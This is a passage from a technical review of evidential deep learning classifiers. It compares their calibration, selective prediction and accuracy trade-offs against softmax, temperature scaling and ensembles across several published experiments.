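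| Model | Share kept | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, kept | Log loss, all | Log loss, kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digamma | 63% | 76.1% | 91.3% | 1.71 | 1.11 |
| Exponential | 56% | 75.2% | 91.4% | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 70% | 79.7% | 89.9% | 0.56 | 0.31 |

Abstention reduced the error rate among accepted predictions from 20–25% to 9–10% for all three methods. The ensemble abstained on the fewest images and had the lowest log loss, but it needed 50 trained networks and 50 passes per image, compared with one of each for EDL.

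Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki conclude that the ensemble's variance separates right from wrong predictions more clearly. The counts behind the table give a different impression.

| Model | Errors on all images | Errors rejected | Right predictions rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digamma | 240 | 185 (77%) | 183 (24%) |
| Exponential | 249 | 201 (81%) | 242 (32%) |
| Ensemble of 50 | 203 | 132 (65%) | 169 (21%) |

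To match Digamma's rates, the ensemble would have to reject about 25 more errors and only about 23 more correct predictions. That is a higher ratio of errors to correct predictions than in its first 301 rejections, and the ratio normally falls as more images are rejected. At these thresholds, the ensemble therefore probably kept more images because it made fewer errors, not because its variance was better at identifying them. One threshold per model isn't enough to confirm this, and an AUROC for each would be more informative.

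Digamma classifies 91% of the accepted images correctly, but its log loss on them is 1.11. Even if each correct prediction had a loss of 0.1, the 55 accepted errors would need an average loss of almost 12, which corresponds to a probability for the true class of less than one in 100,000. The variance test accepted these errors because it can't detect mistakes for which the network has produced a great deal of evidence.

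Accuracy is also a poor measure here of performance on the rarer diagnoses. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its cases that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and macro F1 averages these scores over the classes. On the accepted images, macro F1 was 0.43 for Digamma, 0.52 for Exponential and 0.63 for the ensemble. A clinic would want to see the errors and rejections for each diagnosis before relying on a 90% accuracy.

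The differences in coverage are also uncertain. With about 600 accepted images and an error rate of 10%, the standard error of the measured risk is about 1.2 percentage points, so we can't tell whether the three models operated at the same risk. Coverage also varies between training runs. When Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki trained 50 softmax classifiers on a medical dataset with different random starting weights, the coverage at 10% risk ranged from 56% to 69%. If EDL classifiers vary as much, the gap between Exponential's 56% and Digamma's 63% could be due to the random seed.

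The experiment leaves out the most obvious baseline, rejecting by confidence. A reviewer of the 2020 paper by Laves and colleagues asked for the same comparison. The comparison requires no further training, only a second risk–coverage curve for the same predictions. Without it, the results can't show that the Dirichlet's variance can be used to detect errors that its mean would miss.

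## How training choices trade accuracy against uncertainty quality

A training choice that improves a classifier's accuracy can worsen the quality of its uncertainty, and vice versa. Researchers first noticed this in ordinary softmax networks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a five-layer LeNet, a design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

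In experiments that varied one choice at a time, deeper and wider ResNets had a higher expected calibration error (ECE), even where the extra size reduced the error rate. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but worsened its calibration. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

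One explanation for overconfidence is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the training log loss much further only by becoming more confident. In one run, the test log loss got worse late in training while the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The newest families, such as the Vision Transformer, were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. Within most families, however, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. Longer pre-training had the same effect in the family where it was tested. Choosing a larger model of the same architecture therefore usually trades some calibration for accuracy, while switching to another architecture could improve both.

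The trade-off reappeared in *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), a smaller comparison of six more recent architectures on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for a Vision Transformer. But ConvNeXt was underconfident, whereas Guo and colleagues had found overconfidence. Temperature scaling, which doesn't change the predicted class, reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, so ConvNeXt was then better on both measures.

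*MVC-Bench* (2026) measures the correlation between accuracy and ECE across datasets for medical models that combine images and text. The sign of the correlation depends on the model and the calibration method, and the paper concludes that there is no universal trade-off. This evidence is limited because a correlation across datasets also reflects how difficult each dataset is, and it does not show how changing one model's training would affect its accuracy and ECE.

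In Dirichlet-based classifiers, a trade-off between accuracy and uncertainty quality may be forced or may result from a failure of optimization. It is forced if nothing can improve one without damaging the other. If a better solution exists but training doesn't reach it, optimization has failed, and a different loss or output function may fix the problem. ConvNeXt, for example, did not need to be poorly calibrated to be accurate, because fitting a single constant after training removed most of its miscalibration.

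### The added one causes underconfidence

Standard EDL adds one to the evidence for every class, which limits the confidence that a given amount of evidence can produce, especially with many classes. With 50 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, the confidence is 0.85 with 10 classes but 0.34 with 100. To reach a confidence of 0.9, the network needs 80 units with 10 classes and 890 with 100. Adding one to every class doesn't change which class is predicted, so it damages calibration without directly affecting accuracy.

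A network can learn to output 890 units of evidence, but how easily depends on the function that turns its logits into evidence. Take the log loss of the mean prediction, $\ln S - \ln \alpha_y$, where $y$ is the true class. Its derivative with respect to the evidence for the true class is $1/S - 1/\alpha_y$. With 100 classes and 50 units of evidence, all for the true class, this is −0.013. ReLU and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, pass this gradient to the logit almost unchanged. An exponential output function multiplies it by the evidence, which gives −0.65, close to the −0.66 that a softmax classifier would receive at the same confidence in the true class, 0.34. The exponential function therefore makes it much easier to build up large amounts of evidence, whether that evidence is right or wrong.

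### Learning stops where evidence is near zero

A different problem affects training examples with hardly any evidence. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, trace it to the chain rule. The training signal that reaches logit $z_k$ is a product of two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_k} \cdot \frac{\partial e_k}{\partial z_k}$$

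The second factor is the slope of the output function, which approaches zero along with the evidence for all three of the usual functions.

| Output function | Evidence | Slope | Slope at $z = -5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | $\max(0, z)$ | 1 if $z > 0$, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Softplus | $\ln(1 + \exp z)$ | $\exp z / (1 + \exp z)$ | 0.0067 |
| Exponential | $\exp z$ | $\exp z$ | 0.0067 |

Their theorem states that an example with zero evidence for every class contributes no gradient, whatever its label. ReLU gives zero evidence for every class when no logit is positive. Softplus and the exponential function never give exactly zero evidence, so with them the gradient only approaches zero as the evidence does.

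The signal can still be very weak. With 100 classes and every logit at −5, a softmax classifier would send a signal of −0.99 to the true class's logit. EDL with the log loss and an exponential output would send −0.0066, about 1/150 the size.

A second theorem is that, when all the logits are negative, the exponential function gives an update at least as large as softplus does, and softplus gives one at least as large as ReLU does. The ratio of the exponential function's slope to softplus's is $1 + \exp z$, which is 2 at a logit of zero and 1.007 at −5. The exponential function therefore has almost no advantage over softplus at very negative logits, where learning is slowest, and the important difference is between ReLU and the other two.

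The evidence penalty can move examples into this region. Suppose a training image has 9 units of evidence for a wrong class and none for the true class. The penalty pushes the 9 towards zero, but it contains nothing that would raise the evidence for the true class. If the wrong evidence disappears first, the image ends up with no evidence at all and stops contributing to training. In a softmax network this can't happen, because lowering the probability of one class raises the others. (An image stuck at zero evidence may still recover by luck, since other images keep changing the weights that they all share.)

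A network can stop learning even without the penalty. Pandey and colleagues trained a small ReLU network with the squared-error loss on four handwritten digits. It learned two of them, and its evidence for the other two fell to nearly zero. After 100 iterations its accuracy was still 50%, while a softmax network with the same architecture had learned all four.

Their remedy, called GRED, adds a term that acts directly on the true class's logit:

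$$L_{\text{cor}} = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{K}{S}\, z_y & \text{if } z_y < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The term is weighted by the vacuity $K/S$, which is held fixed when computing the gradient, so the logit receives a signal of $-K/S$ that is not scaled by the slope of the output function. In the example with 100 logits of −5, this strengthens the signal from −0.0066 to about −1. The term fades as evidence grows and vacuity falls, and it switches off completely once the true class's logit is positive.

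### Accuracy with different output functions

Pandey and colleagues compared the output functions on CIFAR-100 using the log loss. They included their own function, SELU, which is exponential for negative logits and linear for positive ones. The table shows accuracy on the most confident share of the test images, and the last column shows overall accuracy. Pandey and colleagues presumably ranked the images by vacuity, which they describe as their measure of confidence.

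| Output function | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 50% | Top 70% | Top 80% | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 99.2 | 98.5 | 90.6 | 77.7 | 70.3 | 55.5 |
| SELU | 99.3 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 89.9 | 85.8 | 75.5 |
| Softplus | 98.7 | 98.7 | 95.9 | 89.9 | 85.8 | 75.6 |
| Exponential | 99.4 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 90.5 | 86.2 | 75.8 |
| Exponential with GRED | 99.6 | 99.4 | 96.4 | 90.5 | 86.3 | 76.0 |

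Accuracy was about 20 points lower with ReLU than with the other activation functions, which were within half a point of each other. With ReLU and the squared-error loss that Sensoy and colleagues originally used, accuracy was about 36%. ReLU did even worse on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy averaged 19.5% over three runs (standard deviation 13.4), compared with about 95% for the others.

On the most confident tenth of the images, however, ReLU is as accurate as the other activation functions. It also worsens the ranking of images by confidence less than it lowers accuracy. The less confident half of the 10,000 test images contains about 89% of ReLU's errors and 93% of the exponential function's. The ReLU network seems to have learned some images well and failed to learn many others, as the theorem would suggest. This is a failure of optimization, because the lower accuracy comes with a worse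 ranking, not a better one.

GRED adds little once the output function is smooth. Pandey and colleagues state that it matches or beats the strongest baseline at every share, but the exponential function without GRED is slightly ahead on the top half (96.54% against 96.40%). On the top tenth, GRED's advantage is two images in a thousand.

### Raising the evidence penalty

GRED makes a much larger difference when the evidence penalty is strong. Without any penalty, Pandey and colleagues found that nearly all test predictions on CIFAR-100 had low vacuity, including the wrong ones. They then attacked the classifier by changing each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Without the penalty, vacuity stayed low even as stronger attacks reduced accuracy. With a larger penalty, vacuity rose during the attack, as a user would want, but accuracy was lower.

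A small penalty slightly improved accuracy on ordinary test images, while a large one reduced it sharply. The predictions also became increasingly underconfident as the penalty grew, both with and without GRED. At a weight of 1.0, the two classifiers had very different results:

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EDL | 34.3% | 1.6% |
| EDL with GRED | about 70% | 26.4% |

Choosing by ECE alone would favor the classifier that is wrong on two images in three. Pandey and colleagues call its ECE deceptively low and attribute it to nearly uniform predictions for many images. With an ECE of 1.6%, the classifier's average confidence must be within 1.6 points of its accuracy, so around 34%. Nearly uniform predictions on every image would give an average of about 1%, so the classifier is probably confident about the images it has learned and close to uniform on the rest. Its probabilities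 may therefore be accurate, even though its answers are usually wrong.

The GRED classifier has the opposite fault, with an average confidence of about 44% if it is underconfident throughout. This fault is much easier to fix. With 100 classes, if all the evidence for a prediction supports one class, a confidence of 0.44 corresponds to about 77 units of evidence. Adding one third to each class instead of one would raise the confidence to 0.70 without changing the predicted class. By contrast, rescaling the probabilities cannot recover the 36 points of accuracy that plain EDL lost.

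GRED recovers most of the accuracy at the same penalty weight, so most of the loss was a failure of optimization. Experiments with very little training data support this. In experiments that adapted a large pre-trained network to CIFAR-100 using five labelled images per class and a penalty weight of 1.0, GRED raised the accuracy of the exponential version from 49% to 77%. It also made the uncertainty more useful. With one minus the confidence as the score, the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from photographs of house numbers rose from 0.633 to 0.882.

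This second result matters because GRED could have made the uncertainty estimates worse. EDL should assign little evidence to difficult inputs, but GRED raises the evidence for every training example that has too little, including ambiguous or mislabelled ones. In the test with house numbers, the uncertainty estimates for unfamiliar inputs did not get worse, but the test doesn't show whether GRED makes the classifier too confident about ambiguous images.

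### A collapse with too much evidence

A classifier can also collapse with far too much evidence. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki trained two EDL classifiers on CIFAR-100 from random weights. When they raised the penalty weight gradually, training succeeded, with an ECE of 0.075. Without the gradual increase, accuracy fell to 1%, the level of random guessing, and the evidence grew evenly across all 100 classes until the strength averaged about ten million. The ECE of this second classifier was only 0.0025 because its mean predictions were nearly uniform.

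The vacuity in this run was about 0.00001, whereas it would be close to one in a classifier that had collapsed to zero evidence. A histogram of the Dirichlet strength distinguishes these two kinds of collapse, but ECE and predictive entropy do not.

The lack of a gradual increase in the penalty weight, which Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki blame, doesn't fully explain the growth in strength. With 100 classes, an even Dirichlet with a strength of ten million has a KL divergence of about 530 from the flat Dirichlet. Even a penalty weight of 0.01 would therefore add about 5.3 to the loss, while the squared-error loss can't exceed 2. The growth looks more like the result of too weak a penalty, since the variance part of the squared-error loss always shrinks as the strength increases.

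### Similar accuracy, different confident errors

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki compared six formulations of EDL to see how much the details matter when training does not collapse. They trained each one with ten random seeds on four datasets, starting from a network pre-trained on ImageNet.

| Formulation | Loss | Penalty | Output function | Adds one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSE Only | squared error | none | softplus | no |
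| MSE Clamp | squared error | KL | softplus | no |
| MSE Soft Adapt | squared error | KL | softplus with learned scale | no |
| MSE Plus One | squared error | KL | softplus | yes |
| Exponential | squared error | KL | exponential | yes |
| Digamma | averaged cross-entropy | on the logarithm of the strength | softplus | yes |

On CIFAR-100, all the formulations except Exponential had similar accuracy. Their log losses differed more, and were generally lower without the added one. MSE Clamp and MSE Plus One differ only in whether they include the added one. On the reliability diagram, MSE Clamp was close to perfect calibration, while MSE Plus One was unstable at low confidence. Removing the added one therefore improved the probabilities without clearly reducing accuracy.

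Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki also report the percentage of incorrect predictions with a confidence above 0.8. On CIFAR-100, this was lowest for MSE Clamp, at 5.3%, and highest for Exponential, at 18.2%. On DermaMNIST, the set of skin lesions, Exponential had the lowest percentage and Digamma the highest, although both were less accurate than the other formulations. Digamma also had the highest percentage on APTOS, a set of retinal photographs, where average accuracy was similar for all six formulations.

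The paper's wording leaves it unclear what these are percentages of. "18.2% incorrect" could mean that 18.2% of all errors have a confidence above 0.8, or that 18.2% of the predictions above 0.8 are wrong. If a classifier makes 1,200 errors on the 6,000 test images and gives 3,000 predictions a confidence above 0.8, the first reading would mean 218 confident errors and the second 546. The two readings could also rank the formulations differently, because the first divides by the number of errors, which is larger for a less accurate classifier.

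The percentages come from predictions averaged over the ten runs, so a single trained network may make more confident errors than these figures suggest. If five networks give a wrong class a probability of 0.95 and the other five give it 0.4, the average is 0.675, and the count misses the five confident errors.

### Why the results for the exponential function differ

Pandey and colleagues found that the exponential function did as well as any on CIFAR-100, but Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki found that it did worst. They used different losses, which is a likely reason for the disagreement. Suppose there are two classes, plenty of evidence, and a probability of only 0.001 for the true class. With an exponential output, the gradient for the true class's logit is −0.999 under the log loss but only −0.004 under the squared error. The exponential function lets evidence build up quickly, and the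 squared error does little to correct that evidence if it favours the wrong class.

An experiment by Pandey and colleagues on handwritten digits supports the same conclusion. With an exponential output, the squared-error loss gave lower test accuracy than both losses based on cross-entropy, with and without the penalty. But the two papers also differ in other ways. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki apply the penalty to the evidence for the true class as well, limit the size of the logits, and start from a pre-trained network. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the loss is only the most plausible explanation.

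The penalty may also explain why Exponential did better on DermaMNIST. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki describe a schedule that divides the penalty weight by the number of classes, which is 7 for DermaMNIST and 100 for CIFAR-100. For an output with 50 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, the weighted penalty would be about four times as large on DermaMNIST as on CIFAR-100. That could limit the exponential function's evidence on DermaMNIST but let it grow too large on CIFAR-100. If so, the schedule, and not just the images, would contribute to the reversal.

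### Adjusting the added constant

*R-EDL* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) replaces the 1 added to each class's evidence with an adjustable constant $\lambda$. It also removes the variance term from the squared-error loss but keeps the evidence penalty.

Changing $\lambda$ can change which of two predictions is more certain, as well as rescaling their confidence. For example, with ten classes, one input might have 50 units of evidence for its top class and 10 for a rival, while another has only 5 units, all for one class.

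| Evidence | Confidence with $\lambda = 1$ | Confidence with $\lambda = 0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 and 10 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

A large $\lambda$ favours the input with more evidence, while a small one favours the input with more consistent evidence. Neither is right in general, so Chen and colleagues choose $\lambda$ based on accuracy on validation data.

They tested a range of values on CIFAR-10. They measured ranking with the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which is high when correct predictions get higher confidence than wrong ones. For unfamiliar inputs, they calculated AUPR with CIFAR-10 images in place of correct predictions and CIFAR-100 images in place of wrong ones.

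| $\lambda$ | Accuracy | AUPR, correct against wrong | AUPR, familiar against unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 83.1% | 98.8% | 85.9% |
| 0.1 | 90.1% | 99.0% | 87.7% |
| 0.3 | 90.1% | 99.0% | 88.1% |
| 1 | 88.5% | 98.8% | 87.0% |
| 1.5 | 86.4% | 98.4% | 86.1% |

All three measures are best at intermediate values of $\lambda$, so lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.1 or 0.3 improves both accuracy and uncertainty quality. Accuracy and AUPR agree partly because AUPR depends on accuracy. With random confidence scores, AUPR would equal accuracy, so a more accurate classifier tends to have a higher AUPR even if its confidence scores rank its predictions no better.

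Accuracy is five points lower with $\lambda = 0.01$ than with $\lambda = 1$, but AUPR is about the same. Since lower accuracy by itself would reduce AUPR, the ranking must be better at 0.01. Choosing between these two settings therefore means trading accuracy against ranking quality, but a designer has no reason to make that trade, because $\lambda = 0.1$ gives higher accuracy and a higher AUPR than either.

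Standard EDL had an accuracy of 83.6% in these experiments. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.1 raised it to 90.0%, and removing the variance part of the loss instead raised it to 88.5%. Accuracy was 90.1% with both changes, so removing the variance part added almost nothing once $\lambda$ was lower. On a harder task with ten classes and five training images per class, removing the variance part alone raised accuracy from 62.5% to 70.8%, and lowering $\lambda$ as well did not raise it further (70.5%).

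R-EDL also improved calibration on CIFAR-10, with an ECE of 3.5%, compared with 20.1% for standard EDL and 40.0% for I-EDL, another variant. Its Brier score was 18 out of a maximum of 200, compared with 41 for standard EDL and 55 for I-EDL. Chen and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for accuracy, so they did not trade accuracy for this improvement.

The R-EDL paper presents its method as a remedy for overconfidence, but its figures suggest that this is not the main fault the method corrects. Overconfidence can't contribute more to ECE than the classifier's error rate, because confidence can't exceed 100%. I-EDL misclassifies 10.8% of the images, so at least 29 of its 40 points of ECE must come from underconfidence. Standard EDL has an error rate of 16.4%, so underconfidence must account for at least about 4 of its 20 points and could account for many more. A smaller constant raises the confidence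 for any given evidence, which would improve the calibration of an underconfident classifier but worsen that of an overconfident one.

### What the penalty makes unavoidable

Better gradients and a smaller constant can't remove every cost of the evidence penalty. To separate its effect from failures of optimization, suppose a network has unlimited data and always finds the best output. There are two classes, and for one kind of input, 70% of the labels are of the first class and 30% of the second. With log loss and a penalty weight $w$, the average loss is

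$$\ln S - 0.7 \ln \alpha_1 - 0.3 \ln \alpha_2 + w \left[ 0.7 \left( \ln \alpha_2 + \frac{1}{\alpha_2} - 1 \right) + 0.3 \left( \ln \alpha_1 + \frac{1}{\alpha_1} - 1 \right) \right]$$

The brackets contain the KL penalty on the evidence for the second class when the label is the first, and the reverse. In standard EDL, both parameters have to be at least one, and the best outputs are then:

| Penalty weight | Best output | Confidence | Vacuity |
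| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | any with mean (0.7, 0.3) | 0.70 | 0.60 or less |
| 0.1 | (2.16, 1) | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 1 | (1.5, 1) | 0.60 | 0.80 |

With the penalty at full weight, the network's confidence is 0.60 when it is right 70% of the time. More data would not help, because evidence for either class counts as wrong whenever the label is the other class. The same can happen with clear labels if the network can't distinguish two kinds of image. The penalty itself therefore probably causes some of the underconfidence that remains with GRED.

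This conflict is between the penalty and calibration. Accuracy in the example doesn't change with the penalty weight, because the predicted class stays the same. Recalibrating the mean prediction on held-out data can also raise it from 0.60 back to 0.70, but the vacuity stays at 0.80.

The experiments on EDL therefore don't show that good probabilities require a loss of accuracy. Most of the large losses came from ReLU, a strong penalty or a badly chosen constant, and in each case another setting recovered much of the accuracy. The evidence for a real trade-off is strongest for vacuity, which hardly responded to errors or attacks without a penalty that also causes underconfidence. On CIFAR-100, GRED's accuracy at a penalty weight of 1.0 was still about six points below its best, and it is unclear whether that gap is unavoidable. Pandey and colleagues varied the penalty with the added constant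 fixed at one, while Chen and colleagues varied the constant without GRED. An experiment that varied both, and compared accuracy with how well vacuity ranks errors, would show how much of the gap a better setting can close.

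## Comparing Dirichlet classifiers with softmax, temperature scaling and ensembles

Most of the experiments so far compare one version of EDL with another. Whether any version is worth using also depends on how it compares with ordinary softmax classifiers and with ensembles of them.

### What a fair comparison needs

The classifiers should share training data, pre-training and a backbone, the part of the network that turns an input into features. Baselines copied from earlier papers make this hard to guarantee. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* lists an accuracy of 83.6% for plain EDL on CIFAR-10, a figure taken from earlier work. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi, 2026) reports an average of 75.4% for EDL over four runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points. A new method could beat either figure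 and still be no better than an ordinary softmax network.

Each method also needs the same tuning budget. Training EDL involves choosing a penalty weight, a warm-up, an output function and an added constant, choices that don't arise for a softmax classifier. Trying thirty settings for a new method and only one for softmax favours the new method even if the two are equally good, because the best of thirty noisy results tends to be higher than a single result.

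Every method should use the same random seeds, so that one can subtract the results seed by seed. An interval around the average difference then shows whether the gap exceeds the variation between training runs.

Finally, a fair comparison should apply temperature scaling to every model, using the same separate calibration split. Reporting results before and after scaling shows how each model performs as trained and which faults a single constant can't correct.

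### Temperature scaling in a Dirichlet model

For a softmax classifier, temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the value that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration split. For the logits (3.33, 0, 0), the confidence is 0.93 at $T = 1$, 0.73 at $T = 2$ and 0.997 at $T = 0.5$. A temperature above 1 therefore corrects overconfidence, and a temperature below 1 corrects underconfidence.

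A Dirichlet model offers two places to apply the temperature. The first is the mean prediction:

$$q_k = \frac{\hat p_k^{\,1/T}}{\sum_j \hat p_j^{\,1/T}}$$

Suppose a network with 100 classes has 50 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, so its confidence is 0.34. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability before renormalizing, which raises the confidence to 0.96. The concentration parameters and the vacuity do not change.

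The temperature can also be applied inside the network, before the output function $f$ turns logits into evidence, so that $\alpha_k = f(z_k/T) + 1$. This changes the strength as well as the mean. With an exponential function and no added constant, it gives the same mean as applying the temperature to the mean prediction, but with softplus the two can differ a great deal. For the logits (20, 10, −5), α is about (21, 11, 1) and the confidence is 0.64. Halving the temperature gives about (41, 21, 1) and raises the confidence to only 0.65, whereas applying the same temperature to the mean prediction gives 0.78. Softplus is nearly linear for large logits, so the evidence for the first two classes stays at about two to one as the temperature falls, and no temperature can raise the confidence above 0.67. Rescaling the mean is therefore safer for correcting the probabilities.

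### An audit on ultrasound images

In *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed most of these rules. They used two ten-class ultrasound datasets, one with 4,403 images and one with 16,520. They split each into 65% for training, 10% for choosing a checkpoint, 5% for fitting the temperature and 20% for testing, and trained every model with the same ten seeds.

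All the models share a small pre-trained backbone. The "simple" networks add one ordinary block of layers. The "full" networks add an attention module, four expert sub-networks and a gate that responds to uncertainty, but have almost the same number of parameters as the simple ones. Arrows in the table show the change from temperature scaling.

| Collection | Model | Macro F1 | ECE | Log loss | AURC |
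| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller | Simple, softmax | 0.783 | 0.078 → 0.031 | 0.455 → 0.376 | 0.051 |
| Smaller | Simple, EDL | 0.778 | 0.057 → 0.044 | 0.457 → 0.443 | 0.088 |
| Smaller | Full, softmax | 0.789 | 0.085 → 0.029 | 0.480 → 0.373 | 0.052 |
| Smaller | Full, EDL | 0.790 | 0.051 → 0.039 | 0.437 → 0.427 | 0.083 |
| Larger | Simple, softmax | 0.923 | 0.017 → 0.009 | 0.121 → 0.087 | 0.003 |
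| Larger | Simple, EDL | 0.927 | 0.048 → 0.013 | 0.137 → 0.109 | 0.010 |
| Larger | Full, EDL | 0.912 | 0.057 → 0.013 | 0.170 → 0.137 | 0.013 |

The two simple networks differ only in their loss, so they give the cleanest comparison. On the smaller collection, EDL has a lower ECE than softmax before temperature scaling but a higher one afterwards. With 880 test images and 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated classifier could have an ECE of 0.02 or 0.03 by chance, so log loss is a better guide. Temperature scaling lowers log loss by 0.079 for softmax but by only 0.014 for EDL. Most of EDL's disadvantage after scaling must therefore come from something that a single temperature can't correct. The cause is probably that EDL's confidence scores are worse at separating errors from correct predictions, since its AURC is much higher although its macro F1 is almost the same.

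On the larger collection, softmax had lower ECE and log loss both before and after scaling. Song and colleagues calculated paired intervals only for comparisons with the full EDL network. After scaling, the simple softmax network's log loss was 0.050 lower than the full EDL network's on both collections, with 90% intervals of 0.030 to 0.071 on the smaller one and −0.004 to 0.104 on the larger. No difference in macro F1 was clear enough to show which model classified better, but softmax had better probabilities and ranking than EDL.

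However, Song and colleagues took the confidence of their EDL networks from the softmax of the logits and not from the Dirichlet mean. With their loss, this makes a large difference. They penalize the full α, including the evidence for the true class, and raise the penalty weight to 1. For a loss of this form, Carlotti and colleagues proved that the best possible α is one plus the true probability of each class. (The audit also weights the classes, which this calculation ignores.)

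Suppose the labels for one type of image split 70:30 between two of the ten classes. The best α is then (1.7, 1.3, 1, …, 1), with a strength of 11 and a confidence of 0.15. The softmax of the corresponding logits gives 0.74, which is close to the correct 0.70. If training came near this optimum, scoring the Dirichlet mean would have shown severe underconfidence, so scoring the softmax instead probably made EDL look better calibrated. The audit is good evidence about networks trained with an evidential loss, but it did not test the Dirichlets they output.

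### Why softmax is a strong baseline

EDL's usual losses average an ordinary loss over the class probabilities that the Dirichlet allows. Hayta and colleagues compare this average with a plug-in loss, which is the same ordinary loss evaluated only at the mean prediction. For smooth losses, they proved that the difference shrinks in proportion to $1/(S+1)$. For the squared error, the difference is exactly the variance part of the original EDL loss. For cross-entropy, with true class $y$, it is approximately

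$$\big[\psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_y)\big] - \big[-\ln \hat p_y\big] \approx \frac{1}{2\alpha_y} - \frac{1}{2S}$$

The first term on the right shows that a large strength is not enough for the approximation to hold; the true class also needs evidence. For (28, 1, 1), the EDL loss is 0.070 and the plug-in loss 0.069 if the first class is true, but they are 3.96 and 3.40 if the second class is true. With ten times the concentration, (280, 10, 10), the losses for a true second class are 3.45 and 3.40. When every plausible class has plenty of evidence, EDL without its penalty therefore trains the mean in almost the same way as an ordinary plug-in loss, such as the cross-entropy used to train a softmax classifier.

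Hayta and colleagues tested several combinations on recordings of 30 spoken commands, using the same backbone and five runs for each. They chose thresholds at which 99.9% of the accepted predictions were correct, then measured the share of all recordings that the classifier accepted and classified correctly.

| Model | Accuracy without abstaining | Accepted and right, by entropy | Accepted and right, by vacuity |
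| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 97.2% | 88.4% | 62.0% |
| Softmax with evidence penalty | 96.8% | 84.5% | 80.4% |
| EDL, cross-entropy | 96.9% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| EDL, cross-entropy, no penalty | 96.7% | 75.6% | 47.1% |
| Plug-in version of EDL | 96.8% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

Softmax with entropy has the best result. The evidence penalty makes vacuity perform almost as well as entropy for softmax and equally well for EDL. The size of softmax's advantage is uncertain because the target allows only one error per thousand accepted recordings, so a few errors determine the threshold. Two standard deviations across runs are 2.4 points for softmax and 5.8 for EDL. With a target of 99%, softmax and EDL are much closer, at 96.5% and 95.8%.

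The plug-in result is harder to interpret. Hayta and colleagues list this model as having no evidence penalty, so it should be compared with EDL without the penalty, which did far worse, especially when scored by vacuity. Under the theorem, the two should train similarly, so the plug-in model may have used the penalty. The match between 83.6% and 81.6% is therefore weak evidence that plug-in losses can replace the averaged ones.

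Softmax's poor result with vacuity is expected, because cross-entropy leaves the strength undetermined. Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evidential Transformation Network* that cross-entropy can approach zero whether the strength stays finite or grows without limit. For example, the logits (0, −20, −20) and (20, 0, 0) give the same softmax probabilities, and so the same cross-entropy when the first class is true. But softplus plus one turns them into strengths of 3.7 and 24.4, and the exponential function turns them into strengths of about 1 and 485 million. Hayta and colleagues' finding that softmax is competitive therefore applies only to its mean prediction.

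### Adding a Dirichlet to a trained network

Chun and colleagues try to supply the missing strength after training. Their Evidential Transformation Network (ETN) leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small network that reads its last hidden layer. For each input, this small network predicts a gamma distribution over a scale factor $a$, and the Dirichlet is

$$\alpha_k = \ln\!\big(1 + e^{a z_k}\big) + b$$

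with one learned constant $b$ for all classes. The prediction is the average of the Dirichlet means for 20 random values of $a$, which requires only one pass through the original network. Temperature scaling uses the same temperature for every input, whereas ETN effectively chooses one per input. Neither changes the predicted class. The training target has a concentration parameter of 10,000 for the true class and one for every other, so the designer still sets the scale of the strength.

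On CIFAR-10, Chun and colleagues trained the network on 95% of the training images and fit ETN and its competitors on the other 5%. ETN was 90.7% accurate and had an AUPR of 99.0% for separating correct from incorrect predictions by confidence. An ensemble of three networks had the same accuracy and an AUPR of 98.9%.

On ImageNet, ETN reached an accuracy of 79.6%, compared with 46.0% for softmax and 27.0% for the ensemble, but those baselines had all their weights retrained on only 10,000 images, which destroyed much of what they had learned. The ensemble's members also differed only in the order of their training data, whereas each network in a typical ensemble starts from its own random weights. On CIFAR-10, the members' disagreement, measured by mutual information, hardly helped to detect unfamiliar images. When those images were photographs of house numbers, the AUPR was 26.7%, about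 what random scores would give.

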